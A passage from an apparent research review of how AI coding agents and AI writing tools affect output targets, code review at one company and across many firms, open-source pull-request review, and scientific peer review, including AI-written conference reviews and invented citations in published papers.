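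The pressure doesn't stop everyone, since every pair included a frequent user with the same manager as the infrequent one. Some teams also had days set aside for learning. Because the interviews come from one company, they can show how the paradox might work but not how often it cancels out the gains.

### When saved time doesn't become a higher target

Public-sector workers report much less of this pressure. Esnaashari, Sippy and colleagues (2026), in *Is generative AI really changing public sector work?*, surveyed 3,362 of them in the UK, the United States, South Africa and seven EU countries. Among those who had used generative AI, 79% said it made them more productive, but only 29% said it had increased what their employers expected of them. In the UK, the EU and the United States, fewer than 20% of users reported increased expectations.

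One possible reason is that many employers didn't know about the saved time. In the EU, 65% of respondents had used generative AI, but only 19% said their organization had adopted AI. Managers can't easily raise targets to match a speedup they don't know about. South Africa fits this explanation. It had the highest rate of organizational adoption, at just over 50%, and its workers must have reported higher expectations much more often to bring the average up to 29%. But four regions are far too few to test the idea, and they differ in many other ways.

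The survey took place in March 2025, when the tools were weaker, and it recruited people through an online platform instead of drawing a representative sample. Expectations might have risen since then. Even so, the survey is good evidence that people can feel more productive for a while without being given more work.

There is also a hint of this outside government. *Metacognitive Scaffolds Create Productive Friction for AI-Assisted Knowledge Work* (2026) cites a large field experiment in which AI saved knowledge workers time without detectably changing their mix of tasks. Employers could still have asked for more of the same tasks, so this is weaker evidence than the survey about targets.

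### The company that set out to double its output

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, by Hao He and colleagues, describes the best-documented output target, set at a company that sells online customer-support software to businesses and has several hundred engineers. In June 2025, its chief technology officer emailed the engineers a goal of using AI to double engineering productivity within twelve months, measured by merged pull requests per engineer per month.

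The company gave the researchers its PR history and logs of AI tool use but took no part in the analysis. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 PRs from January 2024 to April 2026. In the months before the announcement, the average active developer opened 21.2 PRs a month. By April 2026, the figure was 44.3, which met the company's goal two months early.

To find out whether that was because of the target, the AI tools or something else, Hao He and colleagues used staggered difference-in-differences, which the first section introduced. Comparing developers who used AI with those who didn't would have been misleading, because the early adopters were already far more productive before they had the tools.

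Suppose Ana starts using AI in September and goes from 20 PRs a month to 26, a 30% increase, while Ben, who doesn't use AI, goes from 10 to 11, a 10% increase. If Ben's increase reflects whatever affected everyone at the company, AI raised Ana's output by an estimated 18% or so (1.30 ÷ 1.10 ≈ 1.18). It doesn't matter that Ana was already more productive. Other developers start in other months, so the researchers can make many such comparisons and line up the results by how long each person has used AI. The main analysis includes 451 developers who adopted AI and 113 who, according to the tool logs, never did.

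This comparison works only if, without AI, Ana's output would have changed in the same proportion as Ben's. The data offer some support for that, since the adopters' output wasn't rising relative to the others' before they started using AI. But the method can't rule out that Ana decided to work harder in the same month she started using AI.

Hao He and colleagues then split the increase for a typical developer into three parts. Converted from the logarithms in the paper, the effects at the level of AI use in April 2026 are:

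| Part of the increase | Effect on a developer's monthly PRs |
|---|---|
| Starting to use AI | × 1.15 |
| Accumulated use of AI | × 1.57 |
| Remaining change after the announcement | × 0.95 |
| All three together | × 1.72 |

The announcement explains almost nothing in this model, since its estimated effect of 0.95 isn't statistically distinguishable from no change. Output rose mostly as individual developers used AI tools more. If people had simply worked harder to meet the target, output should instead have jumped soon after June 2025, including among those without AI.

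A stricter analysis compares developers only with colleagues in the same calendar month, which removes the effect of anything that affected the whole company at once. In this analysis, starting to use AI raises output by about 12%, and the total increase is 46%. The researchers prefer this lower estimate. The doubling in the company's figures also includes the general rise that the stricter analysis removes.

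The target could still have mattered a great deal, because it led to widespread adoption of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. Most developers started using the tool after the announcement, and they might have started later or used it less without the target. The study had no similar company without a target for comparison, so it can't show how much difference the target made.

The role of accumulated use is also less certain than the table suggests. People accumulate more AI use partly because they write more code, and the AI models improved over the same months. When the researchers tried to isolate the effect of three new model releases, a made-up release in August 2025 appeared to have as large an effect as the real ones, so they couldn't separate the effect of better models from that of more practice. Estimates of the average effect of adopting AI range from about 14% to 42% depending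 on the method, and one of the lower estimates isn't statistically significant. AI fairly clearly raised output, but it's unclear by how much.

The result partly fits the productivity pressure paradox. The gain was small at first and took about nine months of use to approach a doubling, as one would expect if people need time to learn. But the company encouraged experimentation and paid for as much AI as people wanted, so it wasn't the kind of employer Miller and colleagues warn about.

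### Did developers just split their work into more PRs?

Developers don't seem to have met the target by splitting their work into smaller PRs, though that would have been the easiest way. The median PR grew from 35 changed lines to 61, and the share of PRs with ten lines or fewer fell from 31% to 22%. The extra PRs weren't mainly routine maintenance, either. At the level of AI use in April 2026, each developer produced 2.1 times as many PRs that added features as before, and 2.6 times as many bug fixes.

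Developers worked a little more. They were active about 15 days a month instead of 14, and a larger share of their activity was outside normal hours. Hao He and colleagues estimate that the extra days explain at most a fifth of the increase in pull requests.

These checks are good evidence against crude gaming, but they don't show that the company got twice as much useful software. AI tools may write wordier code, and the researchers couldn't see what each PR achieved. As output grew, spending on Claude Code rose from $42 per developer per month in July 2025 to $856 in April 2026.

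### Where the review went

With 3.1 times as many pull requests and only 1.5 times as many reviewers, the company relied mostly on AI review and silent approvals to keep up. Late in the period, it also began to approve some pull requests automatically, with AI review.

The remaining human reviews also became shallower, in addition to the shift from human to automated coverage described in the first section. The share of PRs with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%, while the share approved without comment stayed at around half.

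Percentages can make it look as if people were doing less reviewing, so it helps to convert them into numbers. This rough calculation applies the reported shares to the growth in volume, starting from 100 PRs:

| | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| All PRs | 100 | 310 |
| With a written comment from a human reviewer | 39 | 65 |
| With silent human approval only | 50 | 146 |
| With no human review | 11 | 99 |
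| With automated review | 19 | 260 |

The number of PRs that people commented on grew roughly in line with the number of reviewers. The median reviewer commented on about three PRs a month throughout. Silent approvals per reviewer doubled, and about nine times as many PRs received no human review.

The amount of commented review per person hardly changed, but the company spread it over far more code. How much that matters depends on which PRs went without comments. If reviewers skipped simple changes and kept commenting on the risky ones, the loss could be small, but the study doesn't show how they chose.

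Careful review didn't become faster. Before the surge, one in ten PRs with a substantive human review took longer than about 63 hours from first commit to merge. This cutoff peaked near 114 hours and was still around 73 in 2026. The same cutoff for all merged PRs peaked near 66 hours and then fell, because the company sent a smaller share of them through substantive review. A manager who watched only the overall delay could have wrongly concluded that the review problem was solved.

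The study can't show whether the target made reviews less thorough. The volume of AI-written code might have had the same effect at a company with no target. But the company measured success by merged PRs, so people had a reason to merge quickly and got no credit for reading carefully.

### Nothing obvious broke

The company's revert rate, the share of PRs that developers later undid, fell slightly, and developers' own revert rates didn't rise after they adopted AI. One might expect these rates to rise if the thinner review let many more bad changes through. Reverts per developer rose to about 1.4 times their earlier level, but the number of PRs rose faster.

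Hao He and colleagues also checked whether developers had to fix their code soon after merging AI-authored PRs. Developers were more likely to open a bug fix in the same repository within a week of merging an AI-authored PR than within a week of merging one of their other PRs. But they were also more likely to open a PR for a new feature, which suggests they were just busier. The two increases differed by 0.3 percentage points, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

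Some evidence suggests that reviewers looked harder at AI-authored code. After the mandate, AI-authored PRs drew about 9% more human comments than other PRs by the same author in the same month, after adjusting for size. They also took about 20% longer to merge after the first human review. They were no less likely to get a human review, and they didn't go through more rounds of revision. So reviewers weren't simply approving AI-authored code without scrutiny, although the extra comments and time may also reflect code that was harder to follow.

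This is compatible with the overall decline in substantive review, because reviewers could write a few more comments on AI-authored PRs than on others in the same month while commenting on a smaller share of all PRs than they had a year earlier. By the end of the period, about 90% of PRs were AI-authored, so the remaining 10% are also an unusual comparison group.

These results should count against the most pessimistic predictions. The model in the previous section implies that escaped errors should at least double if reviewers have half the time and nothing else changes. Other things did change here. The AI reviewers may have caught many of the errors that people no longer looked for, or the AI-written code may have had fewer errors. If review had been the only safeguard against large amounts of broken code, someone would probably have noticed more of it getting through.

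### What these measures could miss

A revert requires someone to notice a problem, trace it to a particular change and decide to undo that change. This works well for a broken login page, which users would report within hours, but badly for a security hole that nobody has exploited yet or code that becomes a little harder to maintain each month. People who have read less of the code may also take longer to trace a problem to its source.

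The check for follow-up fixes has similar gaps. It counts only fixes by the same author, in the same repository, within 7 or 14 days, so it misses bugs that a colleague fixes or that appear three months later.

The estimate of 0.3 points is also imprecise. The reported p-value of 0.78 implies a 95% range of roughly −1.8 to +2.4 points. The company labeled about 59,000 PRs as AI-authored, so a true increase near the top of that range would mean more than a thousand additional PRs that needed a fix.

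Rare disasters would not show up in either measure. Suppose one AI-authored PR in 10,000 caused a serious loss of customer data. That would be about six cases among 59,000 PRs, or twelve if thinner review doubled the risk. Six more reverts would hardly change the overall rate, despite the serious harm to customers.

Bug-fix PRs increased more than any other type, but this is the most ambiguous result. Developers may have been fixing old bugs or new ones they had introduced. The researchers couldn't tell which, because they had no data from the company's issue tracker. They also had no data on outages or other incidents, and they conclude only that quality did not drop suddenly.

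An optimist would expect that, but Rasmussen's account of gradual drift would also predict it. Telling these explanations apart would require following the code for longer, or having experts carefully re-review a random sample of PRs from before and after the change.

### How typical is this company?

The company that Hao He and colleagues studied was close to an ideal place to speed up work with AI, because it had many new repositories and no limits on spending for AI tools. Adopting AI raised developers' output by about 44% in repositories created since 2022, but by only 12% in older ones, where the increase wasn't statistically significant. A bank with decades-old software and a fixed AI budget should expect a much smaller gain. The researchers therefore treat their estimates as an upper bound rather than an industry average.

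Other companies won't necessarily have less trouble with review. If AI adds fewer pull requests, reviewers have less extra work. But a company with a small budget might pay for AI that writes code and have little left for AI that checks it, so people would have to do more of the checking. Letting AI approve some changes might be sensible for customer-support software, where the effects of a bug can usually be reversed, but reckless for software that controls a medical device.

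Data from one company can't show which of these differences matter most, but *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) has data on 718 companies.

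## Across many firms, did code review get thinner or stricter?

Code review got stricter on average after firms adopted AI agents. Chen and Stratton, two Harvard economists, found that reviews took longer and drew more comments, and that reviewers sent back a larger share of PRs for changes. This is the strongest evidence against the idea that review collapses wherever AI speeds up coding. The evidence from open-source projects is less reassuring, though some of it looks worse than it is.

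### Hundreds of firms before and after AI agents

The data come from Jellyfish, which sells software for tracking engineering teams. The August 2026 version of the paper covers about 300 million work events at 718 firms from January 2021 to March 2026. The events include code changes on GitHub, calendar meetings, and tasks in Jira, a program for assigning and tracking work. Chen and Stratton can therefore follow a piece of work from the first lines of code to the finished feature. Jellyfish checked the manuscript for confidential information but didn't review the science.

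Like Hao He and colleagues, Chen and Stratton used staggered difference-in-differences, but they compared firms instead of individual developers. This assumes that early and late adopters would have followed parallel trends without AI agents. They think that is plausible because the timing of adoption depends on how long a firm spends on security checks, legal approval and trials, which probably has little to do with how fast it is growing. But a firm might also buy AI agents as part of a wider push for output, and the estimated effect of the agents would then include the effects of that push.

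AI agents, which can carry out longer tasks with less supervision, clearly affected the amount of code, while older AI assistants, which mostly suggest code as people type, made little difference.

A November version of the paper has larger estimates. Pipeline Mag's *Coding Agents Write More Code, but Reviewers Keep Sending It Back* (2026), an AI-written article, gives the review figures from the August version. Woodruff (2026), in *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News*, reports the November figures, which cover 655 firms and run to August 2026. Software Architektur im Stream's *Produktivität mit KI* (2026), a German podcast episode, gives the same November sample of 720,542 developers. The two versions use different firms and periods, so each column below stands on its own:

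| Change after firms adopted AI agents | August version | November version |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | +30% | +44% |
| Pull requests | +23% | +35.7% |
| Finished Jira tasks | Small, not significant | +13.7%, borderline |
| Review time | +49% | +56.1% |
| Comments per PR | +35% | +38.6% |

The August estimates rule out an increase of more than 12% in finished tasks. Tasks might have become larger, which would make a simple count misleading, so Chen and Stratton used machine learning to predict how long each task would take an engineer. The average predicted time didn't change. The November estimate of 13.7% is slightly above the August limit, so the claim that agents don't raise finished output may already be out of date.

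In the August version, reviewers asked for changes on about 25% of PRs, up from 13%. Suppose a firm goes from 100 PRs a month to 123 after adopting agents. The number sent back rises from 13 to about 31, while the number that pass without changes rises only from 87 to about 92. Authors presumably fix and resubmit most of the PRs sent back, which takes more of both authors' and reviewers' time.

### Stricter reviewers or worse code?

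Reviewers may send back more PRs because they have become more demanding or because the code has become worse. The average PR didn't get significantly larger, according to Pipeline Mag, so reviewers weren't just finding more problems in longer changes. In Chen and Stratton's model, AI can lower the quality of the code that reaches reviewers.

If the code did get worse, more change requests don't prove that review became more rigorous. Suppose 20 of the original 100 PRs have a serious flaw, and reviewers catch 65% of them. They send back 13 and miss seven. If they then send back 31 of 123 at the same catch rate, about 47 of those PRs are flawed, and they miss about 16. Change requests and missed flaws have both more than doubled, though the reviewers are as thorough as before.

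The 35% increase in comments per PR is also hard to interpret, because it may include comments from AI review tools. By March 2026, nearly 80% of the firms had used such tools, which wrote 23.3% of review comments, Pipeline Mag reports. If the increase includes those comments, human comments per PR may have risen by only about 4% (1.35 × 0.767 ≈ 1.04). That still wouldn't suggest that human review had collapsed, since people would have written at least as many comments per PR on 23% more PRs.

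A longer review also doesn't always mean closer reading. In the November version, according to Woodruff, a PR waited 59.9% longer for a reviewer, and the review then took 58.5% longer. The longer wait is consistent with a growing queue. The review may take longer because the reviewer reads more carefully, or because the PR goes back and forth while the author fixes it.

The best evidence that firms protected review is the November version's estimate, reported by Woodruff, that coding labor fell by 22.7% while review labor rose by 43.4%. Since PRs rose by 35.7%, review labor per PR rose by about 6%. In terms of the inequality in the first section, these firms handled the larger number of items mainly by putting more hours into review. Whether the 6% increase was enough depends on how much worse the code was.

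Two days before writing about the paper, Woodruff had argued that most teams respond to AI by rubber-stamping code. Woodruff withdrew that claim after reading the new results, but points out that firms paying for engineering analytics are probably more disciplined than most. Newman and colleagues' survey also gives reason to doubt that review simply got stricter, since far more developers reported reviewing less thoroughly than they wanted than reported the reverse. Both findings can be true if reviewers spend more hours on the code but still feel that it needs more.

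### How the gains shrink before release

Demirer, Musolff and Yang also found in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (2026) that AI increases the amount of code much more than the amount of finished software. They combined public GitHub data on more than 100,000 developers with Microsoft's records of who used which AI tools. So many developers use AI privately that present-day non-users make a poor comparison group. The researchers therefore matched each new user with a similar developer active in the same calendar week one year earlier.

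The study separates autocomplete, which suggests code as someone types, from agents that work alongside a developer and agents that work alone. These are the estimated increases 21 to 30 weeks after adoption for autocomplete and for agents that work alongside the developer:

| | Autocomplete | Agents working alongside the developer |
|---|---|---|
| Lines changed | 228% | 741% |
| Files changed | 51% | 187% |
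| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 36% | 109% |
| Pull requests | 11% | 65% |
| Repositories worked on | 14% | 25% |
| Releases | 10% | 20% |

People often start using a tool when they are about to be busy anyway, which could inflate these figures. To test for this, Demirer and colleagues looked at two tools that don't use AI. Subscribing to GitHub Pro had no lasting effect on commits, while adopting Docker, a tool for packaging software, was followed by a lasting 23% increase. Even if that whole increase came from developers being busier, the same effect would explain only a small part of the 109% increase for agents.

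Demirer and colleagues attribute the shrinking gains to human work that code can't easily replace, such as reviewing PRs and preparing releases. Their estimates imply an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI output and human effort. This number measures how well one input can make up for a lack of the other. At zero, extra code would be useless without extra human effort.

A simplified version of one stage in their model shows how strong the limit is. Let $X$ be the amount of code that arrives, $H$ the human effort available to deal with it, and $Y$ the output, with equal weight on code and effort for illustration:

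$$Y = \left(\frac{X^{-3} + H^{-3}}{2}\right)^{-1/3}$$

The exponent of −3 corresponds to an elasticity of 0.25. When $X$ and $H$ are both 1, output is 1. Doubling the code while human effort stays the same raises output by 21%. Multiplying the code by ten raises it by 26%, and adding more code beyond that has almost no further effect.

But the results don't show how much of the limit is due to review. When agents work alongside the developer, lines changed rise to 8.4 times their previous level, PRs to about 1.7 times and releases to 1.2 times, so the increase shrinks mostly before there is a PR to review. Developers may throw away much of what the agent writes, or it may write 500 lines where a person would have written 100. Demirer told MIT Sloan that some bottlenecks are technical and mechanical tasks that people have to do because AI isn't good at them.

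There is also little sign that people used the extra software. Demirer and colleagues found more new apps on three of the four marketplaces they studied, but total use of new apps in their first three months didn't rise on any of them. They could measure quality only indirectly, from ratings and downloads, and they didn't cover software that companies build for internal use. The study is good evidence that counting code exaggerates progress, but only weak evidence about how carefully people reviewed the code.

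### Why most AI-generated PRs on GitHub got no review

Of 33,596 AI-generated pull requests in one study, 61% got no review from a person or from software. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) drew them from public GitHub repositories with at least 100 stars, which are a kind of public bookmark. Taken alone, the figure suggests that people accept AI-generated code without checking it.

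The picture changes when Duma and colleagues compare AI-generated and human-authored PRs within the same repositories. There, the AI-generated ones were slightly more likely to get a review. These percentages, worked out from the counts in the paper, are shares of all PRs in each group:

| | AI-generated, all repositories | AI-generated, repositories with both kinds | Human-authored, repositories with both kinds |
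|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 61% | 29% | 35% |
| Review by AI only | 23% | 41% | 35% |
| Review by at least one person | 16% | 30% | 31% |

In repositories with both kinds of PR, people reviewed almost the same share of each. The high overall figure comes from the remaining repositories, where about 74% of AI-generated PRs got no review.

Many of those repositories may have only one active developer. Someone who works alone and merges an agent's change leaves no review on GitHub, whether or not they read it first. The figure also counts PRs instead of projects. If ten teams with 20 PRs each review 90% of them, and one person merges 300 PRs from an agent without a recorded review, then 64% of all PRs have no review, even though ten of the eleven projects review nearly everything. Stars don't solve this problem, because a popular project can still depend on one person.

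The results for review depth differ from those for coverage. In the repositories with both kinds of PR, people wrote about 43 ordinary review comments per 100 AI-generated PRs and 74 per 100 human-authored ones. Even these counts include remarks such as "thanks" and "lgtm" ("looks good to me"). About a quarter of human comments on AI-generated PRs were instructions to an AI agent, which the researchers counted separately.

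An instruction such as "fix the missing check" shows that someone found a problem, so leaving out such instructions understates human attention. Counting them as review narrows the gap to about 60 comments for AI-generated PRs against 75 for human-authored ones. This still suggests that AI-generated PRs got somewhat less human attention, unless they were simpler changes. The dataset's human-authored PRs are a sample chosen to resemble the AI-generated ones, which makes that explanation less likely but doesn't rule it out.

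Reviews may also have become thinner for reasons largely unrelated to a project's own use of agents. Awan (2026), in *Does Working with AI Agents Change How Developers Code, Test, and Review?*, followed 669 developers in 103 repositories before and after agents arrived. Their reviews became faster, less detailed and more permissive, but so did those of 228 developers in repositories with no agent activity. Awan concludes that a broader trend better explains the change. The agents' arrival did coincide with 77% longer PR descriptions and smaller improvements in testing.

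This comparison may miss some of AI's influence. Developers in the repositories without visible agents could still use AI on their own computers, and their reviewers could be overloaded by work elsewhere. Demirer and colleagues avoided the first problem by matching people with developers from a year earlier. Awan's result is still evidence that a project's own agents don't cause every decline in its code review. It also resembles the fall in comments on PRs with no detectable AI use, described in the first section.

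*3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) builds a theory from practitioners' opinions about what causes these changes, drawing on sources that include Medium essays and a LinkedIn post titled "Code Review Bottleneck Solved with Claude Code." Such posts can suggest causes to test, but opinions can't establish how many errors reviews catch.

### Bugs, outages and security flaws

Woodruff reports that in the November version of Chen and Stratton's paper, bug reports per developer didn't change significantly after firms adopted AI agents, and the estimate was slightly negative. This is some of the best evidence that review held up, because 35.7% more PRs could easily have brought more bugs.

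But the number of bug reports is only a rough guide to the number of bugs. Developers with an AI agent may fix a small bug on the spot instead of reporting it, which would lower the count without making the software better. A report about a misplaced button also counts as much as one about lost customer data. And like reverts, bug reports miss security flaws that nobody has found yet.

The paper has no data on outages or other incidents, as Woodruff points out. Its only account of them comes from one of 21 interviews, in which a junior engineer described outages caused by AI-generated commits. The company then began requiring a senior engineer's approval for AI-generated code. If many other companies also made review stricter because errors had escaped, longer reviews and more change requests could partly reflect earlier failures, but one interview can't show how common this is.

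Code can also get worse without causing an outage. *A Few Pages of Markdown* (2026) cites studies that followed projects over time and found lasting increases in code complexity, maintenance work and warnings from static analysis (software that scans code for likely problems without running it). Not every warning is a bug, and complex code can work well, but it is harder to review and repair, so bug reports that are flat now could still rise later. The existing studies report averages, which could hide large differences in how projects set up their AI tools.

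Companies that sell engineering analytics have published conflicting findings. Faros AI used 2025 data on more than 10,000 developers to compare teams by how much they used AI. It found that teams with high AI use merged 98% more PRs, spent 91% longer on review and had 9% more bugs, as cited in *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026). Jellyfish described an early version of Chen and Stratton's study, which covered 500 companies, and wrote that code quality didn't seem to be suffering.

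Faros AI and Jellyfish both sell tools for measuring engineering work, so reporting a review bottleneck or a successful AI rollout can help them find customers. Teams that use AI heavily may also differ from other teams in ways unrelated to AI. If the Faros figures are accurate, 9% more bugs with 98% more merged PRs means fewer bugs per PR, but users are affected by the total number of bugs.

### Why firms differ

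Much of the difference between Hao He and colleagues' company and the average firm in Chen and Stratton's study may come from how much reviewers' workloads grew. At Hao He and colleagues' company, the load per reviewer doubled. In the August version of Chen and Stratton's study, PRs rose by 23%, the share of workers who did reviews rose by 14%, and the number of engineers didn't change significantly, so there were only about 8% more PRs per reviewer. Under the starting assumptions of the model in the second section, an 8% heavier load raises escaped errors by about a quarter, while a doubled load multiplies them by 5.4.

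Future targets could make the average firm more closely resemble the company that doubled its output. In the November version's simulations, as Woodruff describes them, software output rises by 57.8% by 2031 if review continues at its current pace, and by 341.4% if review speeds up as much as coding. The exact numbers aren't very reliable, since they depend on a model of the next five years. But Woodruff worries that executives will see the gap as a reason to make review look faster, for example by setting a target for time to merge or letting software approve more changes. Better tests and smaller changes could also reduce the time to merge without weakening review.

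Rules about who can approve a change matter too. Assembled's *Code review bottlenecks* describes how the company, which sells customer-support software, built an automatic reviewer after its people couldn't keep up with code from AI agents. Assembled reports 3.5 times as much throughput for large PRs, even though the automatic reviewer generally didn't approve them. That may be because people had more time for large PRs once software handled the small ones. At a firm where every AI-generated change needs a senior engineer's approval, the same amount of code would produce a long queue.

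Hiring doesn't quickly fix such a queue, because reviewers need to know the code. According to Woodruff, people already familiar with the code did 82.8% of reviews in the November version. Pipeline Mag reports that the junior engineer whose company had outages worked on a project where only one senior engineer could approve changes, and that person had time to look at the junior's work about once a week. At that pace, a PR that arrives just after the weekly review and needs two rounds of changes takes about three weeks to get approved. A second programmer could write more code on the first day, but might need months to understand the project well enough to review it.

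Finally, researchers count different things as review. Hao He and colleagues measured the share of PRs with a written comment from a person, Duma and colleagues also counted reviews by AI, and Chen and Stratton measured review time and comments per PR. Suppose a firm introduces an AI tool that writes three comments on every PR, and its human reviewers respond by approving more changes silently. Comments per PR would rise if the count includes the tool's comments, and the share of PRs with any review would reach 100%, but the share with a written human comment would fall. Depending on the measure, a researcher could accurately describe review at this firm as more thorough, more common or thinner.

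## What has the flood of AI-assisted papers done to scientific peer review?

Scientific peer reviewers have far more papers to review than they did a few years ago, and some now let AI write their reviews. More papers with invented citations are also being published. It is harder to tell whether reviewers examine each paper less carefully, partly because they already missed a lot before AI.

When researchers send a paper to a journal, an editor first decides whether it deserves a full review. Turning it down at this stage is called a desk rejection. Otherwise the editor asks a few experts to criticize the paper and recommend a decision. Machine-learning conferences do much the same for thousands of papers at once, with volunteers called area chairs in the editor's role. The reviewers are mostly other researchers, who work unpaid.

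Review capacity grows slowly because it takes years to become an expert, and experts can decline to review. Researchers' availability to review fell by almost a third from 2018 to 2024, according to a reader's calculation from an earlier industry report. The reader was commenting on an article by Josh Dahl, who runs the manuscript system ScholarOne.

An editor who runs out of time can reject the paper, an advantage that people who review patents or code don't have. Throughput pressure may therefore lead journals to reject good papers as well as accept bad ones, and the good papers they reject are hard to count.

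### Where the extra papers went

Journals on ScholarOne received 33% more submissions in the first quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, Dahl wrote in the Scholarly Kitchen, a blog about academic publishing. Growth the year before was 17%. Submissions rose 81% at the smallest journals, which had received fewer than 15 a quarter in 2025, and 20% at those that had received more than 1,500.

As Dahl points out, this could mean that people are sending hastily made papers to the journals least able to screen them. It could also mean that research is growing in fields and countries where accessible journals are the natural choice. Part of the gap may be a statistical artifact, because a journal classed as small because of one quiet quarter will usually seem to have grown a year later.

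Editors responded by rejecting more papers without review. From 2022 to 2025, desk rejections on the platform rose by 72%, while total decisions rose by 43%. Desk rejections per accepted paper rose from 1.69 to 2.49.

The International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), one of the main machine-learning conferences, grew from 1,565 reviewed submissions in 2019 to 19,474 in 2026, according to *Execution and Evaluation* (2026). AI writing tools can't explain all of that growth, since the whole field was growing rapidly. The number of reviews rose even faster, from 4,764 to 75,859. The average paper went from about 3.0 reviews to 3.9, so ICLR's reviewing became more thorough by the simplest measure of coverage.

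But reviewers had to write 16 times as many reviews. Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026) report in *HalluCitation Matters* that conferences in their field, computational linguistics, have lowered the requirements for becoming a reviewer, and that reviewers often have to judge many papers on unfamiliar topics in a short time.

### Five years of submissions at one journal

*More Versus Better* (Gartenberg, Hasan and colleagues, 2026) analyzes 6,957 first submissions to the management journal *Organization Science* and 10,389 reviews, from January 2021 to February 2026. Most studies of AI in science cover only papers that have been made public, but these researchers edit the journal and could also study submissions that had not been. To estimate how much of the writing came from AI, they ran the abstracts through a detection program called Pangram. A check of 230 full manuscripts suggested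 that abstracts are a fair guide on average, though some authors whose abstracts looked human-written had used AI heavily elsewhere in the manuscript.

Submissions were 42% higher in January 2024 to November 2025 than in January 2022 to November 2023. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, so the earlier period includes a year in which people already had it. The number of papers with little or no AI writing fell, while the number with more AI writing grew enough to offset that drop and account for the whole increase.

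This doesn't prove that AI caused the increase, because authors could have switched to AI while the field happened to be growing. The journal's data on business schools are more informative. In 2005, the University of Texas at Dallas began ranking schools by how much they published in a set of journals that includes *Organization Science*. Some schools responded by publishing much more in those journals. Gartenberg and colleagues matched 48 of them with 48 schools that had published about as much before 2005 but responded less.

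After ChatGPT's release, the responsive schools each sent the journal about 0.1 more papers a month than their matches, or a little over one a year. Papers with at least 15% AI writing accounted for all of the difference. Excluding schools in mainland China and Hong Kong reduced the gap to 0.07 and made it less certain. The editors also call their measure of incentives noisy. Still, one would expect this pattern if people who already had output targets used AI to produce more.

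The abstracts also became harder to read. Their average score on Flesch Reading Ease, a formula based on the length of words and sentences, fell by 1.28 standard deviations between January 2021 and January 2026. AI-heavy abstracts had more jargon, but they also had less hedging and more specifics. A formula like this can't tell whether a paper is any good. The editors' decisions after ChatGPT's release come closer to that:

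| AI score of the abstract | Submissions | Desk-rejected | Invited to revise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 15% | 2,754 | 43.7% | 11.9% |
| 15–30% | 771 | 38.9% | 13.1% |
| 30–70% | 717 | 56.8% | 5.6% |
| Over 70% | 473 | 69.6% | 3.2% |

Authors who used AI lightly did about as well as those who barely used it, while heavy users did much worse. Poor readability explains only a small part of this gap. But when Gartenberg and colleagues compared papers by the same author, the link between AI use and rejection was no longer statistically significant. This suggests that authors who rely on AI tend to submit weaker papers anyway, though authors may also turn to AI for their weaker papers, and editors have to read them in either case.

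*Organization Science* coped by recruiting more volunteers, going from six deputy editors to eleven and from about 30 active senior editors to about 60. Individual workloads stayed roughly level for deputy editors and reviewers and sometimes fell for senior editors, although some deputy editors handle more than 250 manuscripts a year. Nearly all the journal's published articles still have mostly human-written abstracts. So review at this journal seems to have held up, though it took a lot more unpaid work.

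Of the rejected manuscripts with AI scores over 70%, 1.9% later appeared in another journal, compared with 0.8% of those with scores under 15%. The 1.9% is only about eight papers, none of them in a selective journal, but the result fits Dahl's concern about where weak papers end up.

### Who wrote the reviews at ICLR 2026?

ICLR (2026) reports that 18,054 reviewers wrote 76,139 reviews for the 2026 conference, about 4.2 each. In autumn 2025, authors began to complain that AI had written the reviews of their papers. Plagiarism Today's *AI Conference Overrun with AI Peer Review* (2025) reports that one researcher who suspected this asked for help on social media.

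Pangram, the company behind the detection program, then screened all 19,490 papers and 75,800 reviews. Emi (2025) reported in *Pangram Predicts 21% of ICLR Reviews are AI-Generated* that 15,899 reviews, or 21%, were fully AI-generated, and that more than half showed some AI involvement.

Pangram sells this software, so its error rate matters. Emi ran the same model on ICLR reviews from 2022, before ChatGPT, and it labeled about one in 10,000 as heavily AI-edited and none as fully AI-generated. Gartenberg and colleagues cite an independent test of Pangram that found fewer than one false alarm per 1,000 human-written texts. Even at one per 1,000, about 76 of the 75,800 reviews would be false alarms. The 21% estimate could be too high if people have started to write more like AI, but false alarms are very unlikely to account for most of it.

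Readers can't tell from the label whether the reviewer read the paper. Someone could study it for three hours, type rough notes and have AI turn them into a review. Emi thinks many reviewers also left the judgment to AI, because reviews with more AI-generated text had higher scores. That is a reasonable inference, but the scores could also be higher because people who use AI for reviewing are more generous or less expert.

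Better evidence on how AI changes a review comes from *Organization Science*, where Gartenberg and colleagues compared reviews of the same manuscript and adjusted for each reviewer's habits. Reviews with more AI writing focused more on theory and less on data, and had no detectable effect on whether editors rejected the paper. Gartenberg and colleagues suspect that editors ignore such reviews and rely on their own judgment or the other reviewers, in which case fewer reviews inform the decision.

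### Invented citations

AI models sometimes cite papers that don't exist. These citations are useful for measuring the rigor of peer review because a cited paper either exists or it doesn't, and anyone can check by looking it up.

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, checked 111 million references in 2.5 million papers and estimate that the four collections they studied gained about 147,000 invented citations in 2025. Some real references always fail to match database records because of odd formatting or obscure sources, so the researchers treated as invented only the rise in the unmatched share above its level before AI writing tools.

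They also compared 2,241 biology preprints (papers posted online before review) with their published versions and found that about 85% of the invented citations remained. This figure could be a little high if some of the unmatched references were real. Even so, it suggests that authors, reviewers and editors together removed only about one in seven.

It doesn't show that reviewers have become less careful, because there is no catch rate from before AI to compare it with. Reviewers probably never looked up many references. Earlier studies found errors in about one in four references in medical journals, according to CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* (2026). In terms of the model in the second section, errors per paper went up, while the share reviewers caught was low all along.

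Invented references are becoming more common. The same CIDRAP article covers an audit in *The Lancet* by Maxim Topaz and colleagues, who found them in one in 2,828 biomedical papers in 2023, one in 458 in 2025 and one in 277 in early 2026. Sakai and colleagues found them in 20 papers at three computational-linguistics conferences in 2024 and in 275, or 2.6% of all papers, a year later. At a computing-education conference, invented references rose from 3 to 17 in a year, according to *Testing Our Foundations* (2026).

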